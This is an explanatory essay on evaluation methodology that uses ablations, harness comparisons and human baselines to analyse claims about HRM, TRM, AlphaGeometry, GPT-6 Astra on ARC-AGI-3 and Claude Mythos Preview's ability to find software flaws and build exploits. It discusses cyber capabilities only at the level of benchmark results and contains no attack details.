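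ARC Prize first ran HRM on 100 hidden tasks, where it scored 32%, 9 points lower than on the 400 public tasks. This was a replication, not an ablation, but it established that HRM's performance needed an explanation, since a model that had merely overfitted the public tasks might have scored 10% or less. ARC Prize describes the drop as on the high side of normal and notes that nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. With these sample sizes, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could also account for much of it.

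#### Replacing the hierarchy

To test the brain-inspired design, ARC Prize replaced the two networks with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and kept the loop, the altered copies and the rest of the training the same. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. The two scored about the same with a single pass through the outer loop. HRM pulled ahead with more passes, but the gap narrowed again as the number of passes grew further.

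Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that HRM scored 39.0% in this analysis and the transformer scored 35.7%, a gap of 3.3 points. On 400 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap of about 3.4 points between two independent scores at that level, so this one comparison can't show that the hierarchy helped.

The comparison also has a confound, which ARC Prize acknowledges. In a single pass, HRM runs its low-level network four times and its high-level network twice. Each network has four layers, so the input goes through 24 layers, counting repeats. In an ordinary transformer of about the same size, the input goes through eight. HRM's extra computation could explain some or all of the remaining gap.

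This confound and the lack of tuning for the transformer both favour HRM, so correcting either would probably make the hierarchy look even less important. Extra computation doesn't automatically help, though, since HRM scored lower with either more or fewer internal steps. It would be reasonable to defend the design as a way to get more computation out of few parameters, but that would support repetition in general without showing that it has to involve a slow planner and a fast worker.

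Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's high-level network and doubled the low-level one to eight layers, which kept the model about the same size. The simplified model did as well as HRM or slightly better, even though HRM used more computation and took 4 hours 21 minutes to train instead of 1 hour 48 minutes. Their graph isn't labeled with the type of puzzle, but their other tests used Sudoku, so the result may not carry over to ARC-AGI.

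*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a later comparison of five designs, reports that HRM and two kinds of looped transformer steadily corrected their Sudoku answers over 16 steps, while a plain transformer kept getting more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. The plain transformer probably did much worse here than in the tests by ARC Prize and by Ge and colleagues because it didn't pass its state from one step to the next, whereas theirs ran inside HRM's outer loop. Replacing HRM with "a transformer" can therefore test either the hierarchy or all repetition, depending on whether the outer loop is kept.

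#### Shortening the loop

The outer loop had a much larger effect. Going from one pass to two, which adds a single round of refinement, raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Letting the model learn when to stop changed the score by only a few points compared with always using 16 passes.

ARC Prize also measured the loop's effect in training separately from its effect at test time. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Giving the first model more passes at test time raised its score relatively little.

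Retraining the model without the refinement loop showed that refinement mattered a great deal, mostly because of what the network learned while training with it. The finished model's single-pass answer already includes that benefit, so if the evaluators had only shortened the loop in the finished model, they would have concluded that refinement hardly mattered.

The ablation doesn't explain what happens inside HRM's refinement loop. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error on an individual Sudoku typically stayed flat for many passes and then dropped to zero in one. The gradual improvement that the word "refinement" suggests appears when the error is averaged over many puzzles. HRM could also fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell. They argue that the model repeatedly guesses at a solution. Adding easier puzzles to the training data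 fixed the failures on simple puzzles and raised accuracy on hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

#### Removing the other training tasks

HRM trained on example pairs from 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks. This was legitimate because the model never saw the answers to the test grids. ARC Prize removed the 560 other tasks and trained the model again. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so the model kept about three quarters of its score without training on any other tasks. The result means that HRM mostly learned each puzzle's rule from that puzzle's own examples, through hours of training, instead of acquiring a general skill and applying it to new puzzles.

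The 31% still includes any gain from what the model learned on one evaluation task and applied to another. Training a separate model on each task would remove that too. ARC Prize didn't have time to do this, but guessed the score would be close to the 21% that an earlier system achieved this way.

The opposite ablation, training on the 560 other tasks alone, would make little sense for HRM. At test time the model receives only the new grid and a code number for the puzzle, without the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. It has no way to work out the rule for a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data.

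HRM's developers told ARC Prize that letting the model read the examples directly would be a complex engineering challenge. They said that in earlier versions, reading the examples had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but code numbers had done much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize didn't try to replicate this, and its article reports no reply from the developers about the hierarchy.

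Ablating the altered copies had a smaller effect. Training with 300 copies of each puzzle did almost as well as training with 1,000, and even 30 came within 4% of the best result. The copies mattered more for training than for the final vote.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau then rebuilt the system without a hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one two-layer network, which alternates between updating a kind of scratchpad and revising the answer. With 7 million parameters, about a quarter of HRM's, it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with HRM's published 40.3%. The 4-point lead may be partly luck, but TRM did as well without the hierarchy, which is strong evidence that the hierarchy wasn't necessary.

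TRM differs from HRM in much more than the hierarchy, so comparing the two models is another test of whole systems. To separate the effects of the changes, Jolicoeur-Martineau put HRM's features back into TRM one at a time and retrained it on very hard Sudokus. The last column shows how much worse each version did than the full TRM.

| Version | Sudokus solved | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4% | – |
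| With HRM's method of learning when to stop | 86.1% | 1.3 |
| With two separate networks | 82.4% | 5.0 |
| Without averaging the network's weights over time | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| With four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% | 7.9 |
| With self-attention, the usual transformer mechanism | 74.7% | 12.7 |
| With HRM's number of repetitions | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| With HRM's shortcut for training | 56.5% | 30.9 |
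| HRM itself | 55.0% | 32.4 |

The seven separate losses add up to 79 points, but TRM beats HRM by only 32.4, so the changes evidently depend on one another, like the checker and the second attempt. Most of the dependence seems to involve the training shortcut. To save memory, HRM's training traces an error back through only the last two network runs in each pass, while TRM's traces it through a full cycle of seven. With the shortcut restored, TRM scores 56.5%, so the other six changes together add only about 1.5 points to HRM's score. They add much more when training uses the full cycle. The table doesn't include a version of HRM with only the shortcut removed, which would show how much that change adds by itself.

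The row with two separate networks comes closest to testing the hierarchy. Using two networks doubled the number of parameters and lowered the score by 5 points. With 423,000 test puzzles, sampling error is tiny, but the table gives only one score for each version and no spread across training seeds. A 1-point difference between versions may therefore be due to the seed, and even the 5-point drop would be more convincing with several seeds.

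Jolicoeur-Martineau also compared the two models at similar depths, counting a layer again each time it runs. With 24 layers per pass, HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudokus, while TRM solved 81.9% with 20. Doubling HRM's depth to 48 raised its score only to 61.6%, so having more layers can't explain TRM's advantage. The computation still isn't fully equal, because each TRM training step uses more memory to trace errors through more runs, while HRM needs an extra pass to learn when to stop.

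A component can also help on one task and hurt on another, so an ablation run on only one task can be misleading. Replacing self-attention with a simpler mechanism raised TRM's Sudoku score by 12.7 points, but lowered its maze score from 85.3% to zero and its ARC-AGI-1 score from 44.6% to 29.6%. The simpler mechanism handles large grids badly, and the maze and ARC grids have up to 900 cells, while a Sudoku has 81.

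#### Testing the finished model

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a trained TRM without retraining it. They ran the copy that ARC Prize had published for verification on the 400 public evaluation tasks.

| Change to the finished model | Score |
|---|---|
| None: 1,000 altered copies and a vote | 40.00% |
| One unaltered copy, no vote | 29.25% |
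| Same blank code number for every puzzle | 0% |
| Random code number for each puzzle | 0% |
| Answer taken after the first of four cycles, with the vote | 38.25% |

More than a quarter of the score came from the vote. This doesn't necessarily conflict with ARC Prize's earlier finding that reducing the number of votes made little difference to HRM. Its tests shrank the pool without eliminating it, and a small pool could provide most of the benefit.

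The zeros are better read as the result of an input ablation than as evidence that the code number is the most important part of the model. Like HRM, TRM isn't given a puzzle's examples at test time, so the code number is its only information about which rule to apply. With a random number, it may well apply the rule of some other puzzle. A person who saw a coloured grid and no examples would also score about zero. The result shows that this trained model needs its code numbers, but it doesn't show how well a model would do if it had been trained to use the examples instead.

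The result for the cycles resembles the one for HRM's loop. Taking the answer after the first cycle lowered the score by only about 2 points, and extending the process from four cycles to six changed nothing. Roye-Azar and colleagues add that repetition may still have been important in training. The Sudoku ablations suggest that it was, though on a different kind of puzzle. Retraining TRM with fewer repetitions lowered its score by 13.7 points.

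### AlphaGeometry

In an older case, a random replacement raised doubts about a neural network in AlphaGeometry, a system that Google DeepMind presented in *Nature* in January 2024. AlphaGeometry proves geometry theorems from school competitions using a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies fixed rules to derive every fact it can from the problem. If those facts don't complete a proof, the language model proposes an extra point, such as the midpoint of a line, and the engine tries again with that point added. Choosing these points is the step that seems to require ingenuity, and the developers trained the language model to do it on about 100 million synthetic problems.

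AlphaGeometry's announced score was 25 out of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers also ran a replacement ablation, in which hand-written rules instead of the language model chose which extra points to add to the diagram. That version solved 18. Taken at face value, the difference means that the language model added seven problems to the score.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) say in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that the rules in that ablation were rather weak. The rules always added the same kind of point in the same situation, such as a particular midpoint whenever two others were already in the diagram. When Duan and colleagues let a program add points at random, it solved 25 of the 30 problems. They also checked AlphaGeometry's published proofs and found a mistake in one, which assumes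 without proof that three points lie on a line. By their count, AlphaGeometry had solved 24 problems.

Random points can work because the engine checks every attempt. A bad point wastes some time but can't produce a false proof if the engine is sound, so a program can try thousands of them and needs only one success. Repeated sampling does well for the same reason when software can check the answers.

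It would be easy to conclude that the language model had contributed nothing. But Duan and colleagues had also built a new symbolic engine. On the same machine, it took 1.75 seconds per problem on average, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's, and they put the overall speed-up at roughly 20 times. The new engine can also handle two definitions of the same point, a common technique in geometry that AlphaGeometry's engine doesn't allow. So two parts changed at once:

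| Source of extra points | AlphaGeometry's engine | New engine |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 24 | Not tested |
| Hand-written rules from the original ablation | 18 | Not tested |
| Random choice | Not tested | 25 |

The setups that solved 24 and 25 problems differ in both the engine and the use of a language model, so comparing them mixes the effect of the new engine with the effect of losing the language model. If random points with the old engine solved 24 problems, the language model was never needed, but if they solved only 16, it was valuable and the new engine made up for its absence. Running the language model with the new engine would show whether it still adds anything once the engine is fast. Even if the setups differed in only one component, a difference of one problem out of 30 would be uninformative.

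Duan and colleagues collected a larger and generally harder set of 409 problems, with difficulty ratings from human solvers. They ran all the methods on the same 64-core machine, with an additional graphics processor for AlphaGeometry's language model. The random-point method solved 204 problems and AlphaGeometry solved 177. Duan and colleagues chose the number of random attempts so that the engines would run about equally often, which removes the most obvious advantage of a faster engine. A faster engine still has some advantage, because each run had to finish within 60 seconds and a slower engine will hit that limit more often. The random-point method's entire lead came from the easier problems. Each method solved 15 of the 136 problems rated 4 or higher on a 7-point scale.

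Their data include one clean ablation, which tests how points are chosen rather than the language model. Their own system, HAGeo, uses the new engine and prefers points with promising properties, such as a place where three lines meet. With the same engine and 2,048 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 263 of the 409 problems, against 204 for random points. With 8,192 attempts, the scores were 287 and 218. Choosing points well therefore helps a lot even with a fast engine, and random points still solved far fewer problems than HAGeo when given four times as many attempts. The comparison weakens the claim that a neural network is needed to choose the points.

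AlphaGeometry2, a neural system from 2025, solved all 30 problems in the original test, compared with 28 for HAGeo. It combines several language models, but it also has a faster engine, can handle two definitions of the same point, and lets different searches share what they find. Its perfect score shows that a system with neural guidance can beat random choice on these problems, but not how much of the improvement came from the language models. The 30 problems can no longer help answer this, since no version can score higher, and the comparison on the 409 harder problems doesn't include AlphaGeometry2.

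## Separating the model from its harness and its hints

The AlphaGeometry comparison changed two parts at once, and announcements of new models often do the same. A company trains a new model, improves its harness in the same months, and publishes the new pair's score next to the old pair's. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs four scores, from two models that each run in two harnesses. In this invented example, the announcement would report a rise from 40% to 56%:

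| | Plain harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 54% |
| New model | 52% | 56% |

Each column shows the effect of changing the model, and each row shows the effect of changing the harness. The new model scores 12 points higher than the old one in the plain harness but only 2 points higher in the improved one, so a customer who already has the improved harness would gain little by switching models. The model and harness improvements overlap, as the search tool and the project notes did. The 16-point rise is between diagonally opposite cells, where both the model and the harness differ, so it doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

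### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles that HRM attempted, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score for a level depends on the ratio of the human testers' baseline action count to the system's. The formula squares this ratio, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it chose to test models without a harness, so that scores would reflect the models and not the work of engineers who build software around them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes early tests that give some support to this choice. Researchers built general harnesses but targeted only three of the public games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

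But some software still has to pass the game to the model and decide how much of the history to keep. ARC Prize's version threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest history once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and summarising old history instead of dropping it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model no longer had to work out the game again before each move, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

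In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses on games that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet. The *Standard* harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra keeps private reasoning and summarises long histories. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies.

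| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in their columns and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, changing the harness changes the score by 36 to 80 points. Extra spending can't explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter run was cheaper at every setting.

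ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean very little. Luck might also explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Alternatively, a model without private reasoning may have to work things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

For the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same hidden games, one of the four scores is missing:

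| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The left column supports the claim that Astra is much better than Sol at these games when both have the same minimal interface. The bottom row shows how much Astra gains from its developer's context management. The 99.9% is evidence of how well Astra could perform for a customer with those settings on, at least on tasks like these. ARC Prize's finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels also comes from the Provider Adapter harness.

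The widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, changed both the model and the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how it spread and admits that TNW's own launch coverage used it. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses Astra's harness and says that the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

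Sol's July result gives a rough estimate of the missing score. If the two settings helped as much on the hidden games as on the public ones, Sol would score about 22% if they multiply the score, or 33% if they add a fixed number of points. Astra's lead in the Provider Adapter harness would then be about 67 to 77 points instead of 92. That is still a huge improvement, and TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. The harness kept Astra's reasoning, but the result also depended on the quality of that reasoning.

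OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which is true with the Provider Adapter harness but not with the Standard one. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalization but said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It will now publish labeled scores from both harnesses for future models.

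### One harness for everyone, or the best one for each

Giving every model the same software doesn't guarantee equal treatment. After OpenAI published a higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol, people disagreed about whether ARC Prize had accessed Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet distinguishes harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", which he rules out, from general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies creates a parity issue, but he accepts this as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

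A second problem with that headline's comparison is that Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the hidden ones. ARC Prize's March paper describes the public games as easier, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

The fair choice of harness depends on the claim. A shared minimal harness suits a comparison of models, provided it doesn't disable something one of them relies on. A buyer learns more from each developer's recommended setup. A harness built for one benchmark shows what a model and a team of engineers can do together. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% in the harness it built. Scores that high would not distinguish Opus 5 from Astra. But this is a vendor's figure, and ARC Prize itself released a harness that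 scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence until it is confirmed on hidden games.

Small changes to a harness can also affect scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction to encourage an agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then reminded the agent of its goal and resumed the conversation. The average ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and effort. The runs also cost more, and Rodionov says he can't separate the effect of better use of information from that of additional computation.

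He also used a script to restart each game after a loss, following a rule already in the agent's instructions. This closed roughly 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to an agent designed for ARC-AGI-3. The script applied the rule reliably but added no new facts about the games.

Rodionov also describes a larger version of the two-by-two test, in which Bandel and colleagues crossed five models with five agent designs on six benchmarks. Among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the agent design did, although design still made a real difference for any given model.

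### What Anthropic compared

Hints raise a different problem from the one Rodionov studied, because they give the model information that the test may require it to find. They were central to a dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic limited access because the model was skilled at finding software flaws and building working attacks from them. The company had a commercial interest in the claim that this model was far ahead, because it sells access to its models and, according to Anthropic (2026), its partners in the programme it launched with the announcement included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

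*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

In another test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale of severity. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the mildest grade 150 to 175 times, the second grade about 100 times and the third grade once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades and ten in the most severe. These results reflect finding flaws as well as exploiting them, and they suggest that performance at least doubled on the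 same targets.

Most of the publicity went to individual flaws that nobody had noticed before, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues found these flaws by running many copies of the model in a simple harness. Each copy focused on a different file and could run the program to test for suspected flaws, and a final copy assessed whether the reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

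Finding a new flaw, like solving an Erdős problem, proves that the model did it but doesn't show that an older model would have failed. A control would run Opus 4.6 through the same search of the same projects. Anthropic never claimed that older models were poor at finding flaws. Its post, quoted in *Claude Mythos preview* (2026), describes Opus 4.6 as extremely competent at finding them but much less effective at building attacks.

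### Giving small models the relevant code

AISLE, a security company, soon challenged the idea that this work needed a restricted model. It runs a bug-finding system that can use models from several developers, so it gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reached that same conclusion. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, extracted the relevant code and gave it to small or inexpensive models, with some background on what the code did. The models had no tools and got one request each, with follow-up questions in some tests.

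All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model recovered the full chain of reasoning, several recovered part of it, and one declared the code secure. Fort concluded that small models could recover much of the analysis in Anthropic's showcase.

The two companies' results differ in both the model used and how much code it had to search. Anthropic had Mythos Preview search whole projects, while Fort had small models examine code that someone had already picked out, which in effect gave them the location that Anthropic had spent a thousand runs looking for. Some of his prompts also hinted at the kind of mistake to consider. Fort acknowledges all of this and calls his results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

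He replies that a good harness narrows the search anyway, so the isolated code resembles what a model would see inside a real system. That seems a fair description of such systems, but here a person who knew the answer did the narrowing. Showing that a cheap model and a good system are enough would require the system to find the right function among thousands without that knowledge.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another security company, tested how much the narrowing mattered. Semgrep gave five models the same two flaws, first as the whole file and then as only the function with the flaw. Each model had eight runs per flaw in each form. The models put the right flaw first in 3 of 80 runs when given whole files. Given only the function for the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each identified at least part of what was wrong in all eight runs. For the OpenBSD function, Opus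 4.6 identified at least two of the flaw's three elements in every run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw in all eight.

Semgrep's headline says that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", which is stricter than its function-level results suggest. The headline seems to count only complete and reliable explanations. Eight runs are also too few to rule out an occasional success, since a model that fails all eight could still have a success rate of up to 31% at the 95% confidence level. Semgrep describes only a simple prompt, whereas Anthropic's agents could run the software and test their ideas.

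Cutting a file down to one function gives the model less to read and also shows it where to look. An evaluator could separate these effects by adding a third version that includes the whole file and the function's name. If scores rose as much as they did with the isolated function, the gain would come from knowing the location rather than from having less text.

The two companies' prompts may explain another difference. In a later set of runs, Fort found that DeepSeek R1 spotted the FreeBSD flaw three times out of three when given the isolated function. In Semgrep's version of that test, the model spotted it between zero and four times out of eight; the exact number is unclear because Semgrep's text and tables disagree. The prompts differed, and the exact model version and the grading may have too, so any comparison between the two posts has to allow for all three.

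Semgrep had an interest in the outcome because it sells software that scans code using fixed rules. It recommends using such a scanner to choose targets for a language model, and it describes this finding as "not unwelcome".

### Testing on repaired code

A test that uses only flawed code can't distinguish a good detector from a program that always answers "flawed", because both score 100%. After Fort's post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a very fair test and ran both versions through seven models, mostly three times each.

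The models reported a flaw in all 20 runs on the original code and in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Three of them gave the same verdict on both versions every time. Those three explained the original flaw largely correctly, so they weren't guessing blindly, but their verdicts gave no information about whether the flaw was there. GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that judged both versions correctly in every run.

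False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Let $d$ be the share of flawed functions that a detector reports, $f$ the share of sound functions that it wrongly reports, and $b$ the share of all functions that have a flaw. The share of its reports that are correct is

$$\text{correct reports} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and 10 of them are flawed, so $b$ is 0.1%.

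| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flaws found | False alarms | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 50% | 10 | 4,995 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |

The detector in the last row finds the fewest flaws but is probably the most useful to a small team of volunteers. With the second detector, they would have to read about 500 reports for each real flaw. Ranking the four detectors by detection rate alone would put them in almost the opposite order.

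Fort's 13 out of 19 should not be used in this formula, because a repaired function differs only slightly from the flawed one. This makes it an unusually hard case, and false alarms on ordinary code may be much rarer. An evaluator needs both repaired functions and a random sample of ordinary, sound ones. Comparing each repaired function with its flawed version shows whether the model's verdict depends on the flaw, as the paired tissue samples in *PathoJev* did for images. The random sample shows how many false alarms to expect in practice.

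The random sample has to be large. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in three runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 different sound functions with no false alarms.

Fort argues that false alarms show why the system around the model matters, since another part of the system can check each report. This can work, as when Anthropic's agents ran the software to confirm their findings. Rejecting a false alarm automatically takes some computing time but no human time, so evaluators should measure the false-alarm rate at the point where reports reach people. Fort's test stopped well before that point, so it can't show how many errors AISLE's own checks would catch.

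### Discovery and attack-building

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw and building a working attack from a known one, which the debate had tended to mix together. For the second ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had found it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they relied on results from an early version that was weaker than the one Anthropic released.

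Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models with that budget might also have found far more flaws than before. Both the models and the spending changed, so the count doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

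By contrast, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that those tools were already very good.

It may also mean that curl had few flaws left. The earlier tools got the credit for whatever they found, just as the first of two overlapping components does. As the table of detectors shows, even a good detector's reports will mostly be false alarms when the code is nearly clean, so four false alarms out of five reports is not necessarily a bad result. The maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were.

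Two benchmarks from the spring of 2026 give every model the flaw at the start, so they measure how well it can build an attack but not whether it can find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Anthropic, which ran the Claude trials itself. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in a browser component and puts every model in an identical harness with up to 300 turns. Mythos Preview reached the highest level of attack on 21 flaws. No other model reached that level on any flaw in the same harness, though one did on two flaws with a private harness. The benchmark's developers checked the results Anthropic submitted.

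ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws and runs each model in its developer's recommended harness for up to two hours. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Counting attacks through other weaknesses would have raised the totals to 226 and 36, which is why the benchmark has a second model check which flaw each attack used. The two benchmarks take opposite approaches to making the harness fair, and Mythos Preview easily beat Opus 4.6 in both, so the harness is unlikely to explain its lead.

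These tests reveal at least as much as Fort's prompts did, but every model, including Mythos Preview, gets the same information, and the claim is only about what a model can do once it has that information. A hint becomes a confound when only one side of a comparison gets it, or when the conclusion is about a model's ability to find what the hint revealed.

| Test | Held fixed | Changed | What it can show |
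|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, open-source projects | Targets and number of runs | Claude model | Whether Mythos Preview causes more and worse crashes than earlier Claude models |
| Fort, first test | Isolated code and hints | Small or inexpensive model | Whether such models can analyse a flaw that someone has located |
| Fort, follow-up | Model and function | Whether the code was repaired | Whether the verdict depends on the flaw |
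| Semgrep | Model and flaw | Whole file or one function | How much narrowing the search helps |
| Epoch AI, recorded flaws | 21 organisations | Period, including both models and spending | That people found more flaws, but not why |
| ExploitBench | Known flaw, harness and turn limit | Model | Attack-building in one shared harness |
| ExploitGym | Known flaw, prompt and time limit | Model and its recommended harness | Attack-building by each model in its usual setup |

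Newer models have beaten the scores on both benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 100% on ExploitBench for Astra, without the safeguards it puts on the public version. Astra might have seen some of the older flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set from flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. According to TNW, OpenAI later changed Sol's figure to 11.5%, which came from an effort setting that customers can't buy, and said it was looking into restoring the 5.5%.

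None of these tests has Mythos Preview and a small model search the same large project under the same conditions. A fair comparison would give both models the same harness and budget, withhold the location of every flaw, and include repaired copies of the code to count false alarms. If Fort is right that the system matters more than the model, the small model should perform nearly as well as Mythos Preview. AISLE already has a system that can switch between models, so it could test the small model now, but it would need Anthropic's permission to test Mythos Preview.

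## Comparing a system with people

An evaluator who compares two models can give both the same prompt, tools and budget. People are harder to standardise because they have different training, get tired, expect to be paid and vary a great deal. So "human level" doesn't refer to any particular score until somebody has decided which people to test and under what conditions.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed the literature on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, the study of what you can infer from a test result about the thing you wanted to measure. They used this review to derive recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline, then turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They conclude that existing baselines are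 neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and models reliably, although claims of "super-human" performance are often based on them.

A baseline that fails an item on a checklist may still give roughly the right number, but a reader can't tell whether it does. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, therefore requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

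### Decisions that set the human score

| Decision | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Which people | Specialists outscore novices in their own field and may do no better outside it |
| How many | In a group of five, one unusually good or bad participant moves the average a lot |
| Recruitment and pay | Puzzle enthusiasts volunteer for puzzle studies, and a flat fee gives nobody a reason to persist with a hard item |
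| Tools | A search engine can turn a test of knowledge into a test of searching |
| Time and practice | After a few worked examples, people know what the test wants |
| Items | If people get an easier sample of the questions, the system looks worse than it is |
| Summary | The average person, the best person and the pooled group can have very different scores |

An average taken over only a few people is an imprecise estimate of human performance, even when the test is long. Suppose the scores of individual experts on some test have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average over $n$ experts is then $15/\sqrt{n}$. With 30 experts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either side of the average. With five, it extends about 19 points, so if the five average 60%, a system that scores 70% isn't clearly better than the average expert. Giving each of the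 five a thousand questions would measure their own ability precisely, but the average for experts in general would still be estimated from five people. Comparing their answers with the system's question by question doesn't change that.

### Two human scores from one study

ARC Prize (2025) listed two human scores when it launched ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the grid puzzles that HRM attempted. The average tester scored 60%, and the entry for "at least 2 humans" was 100%. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached about 85% in early 2026, which was well above the average tester's score but clearly below the "at least 2 humans" score.

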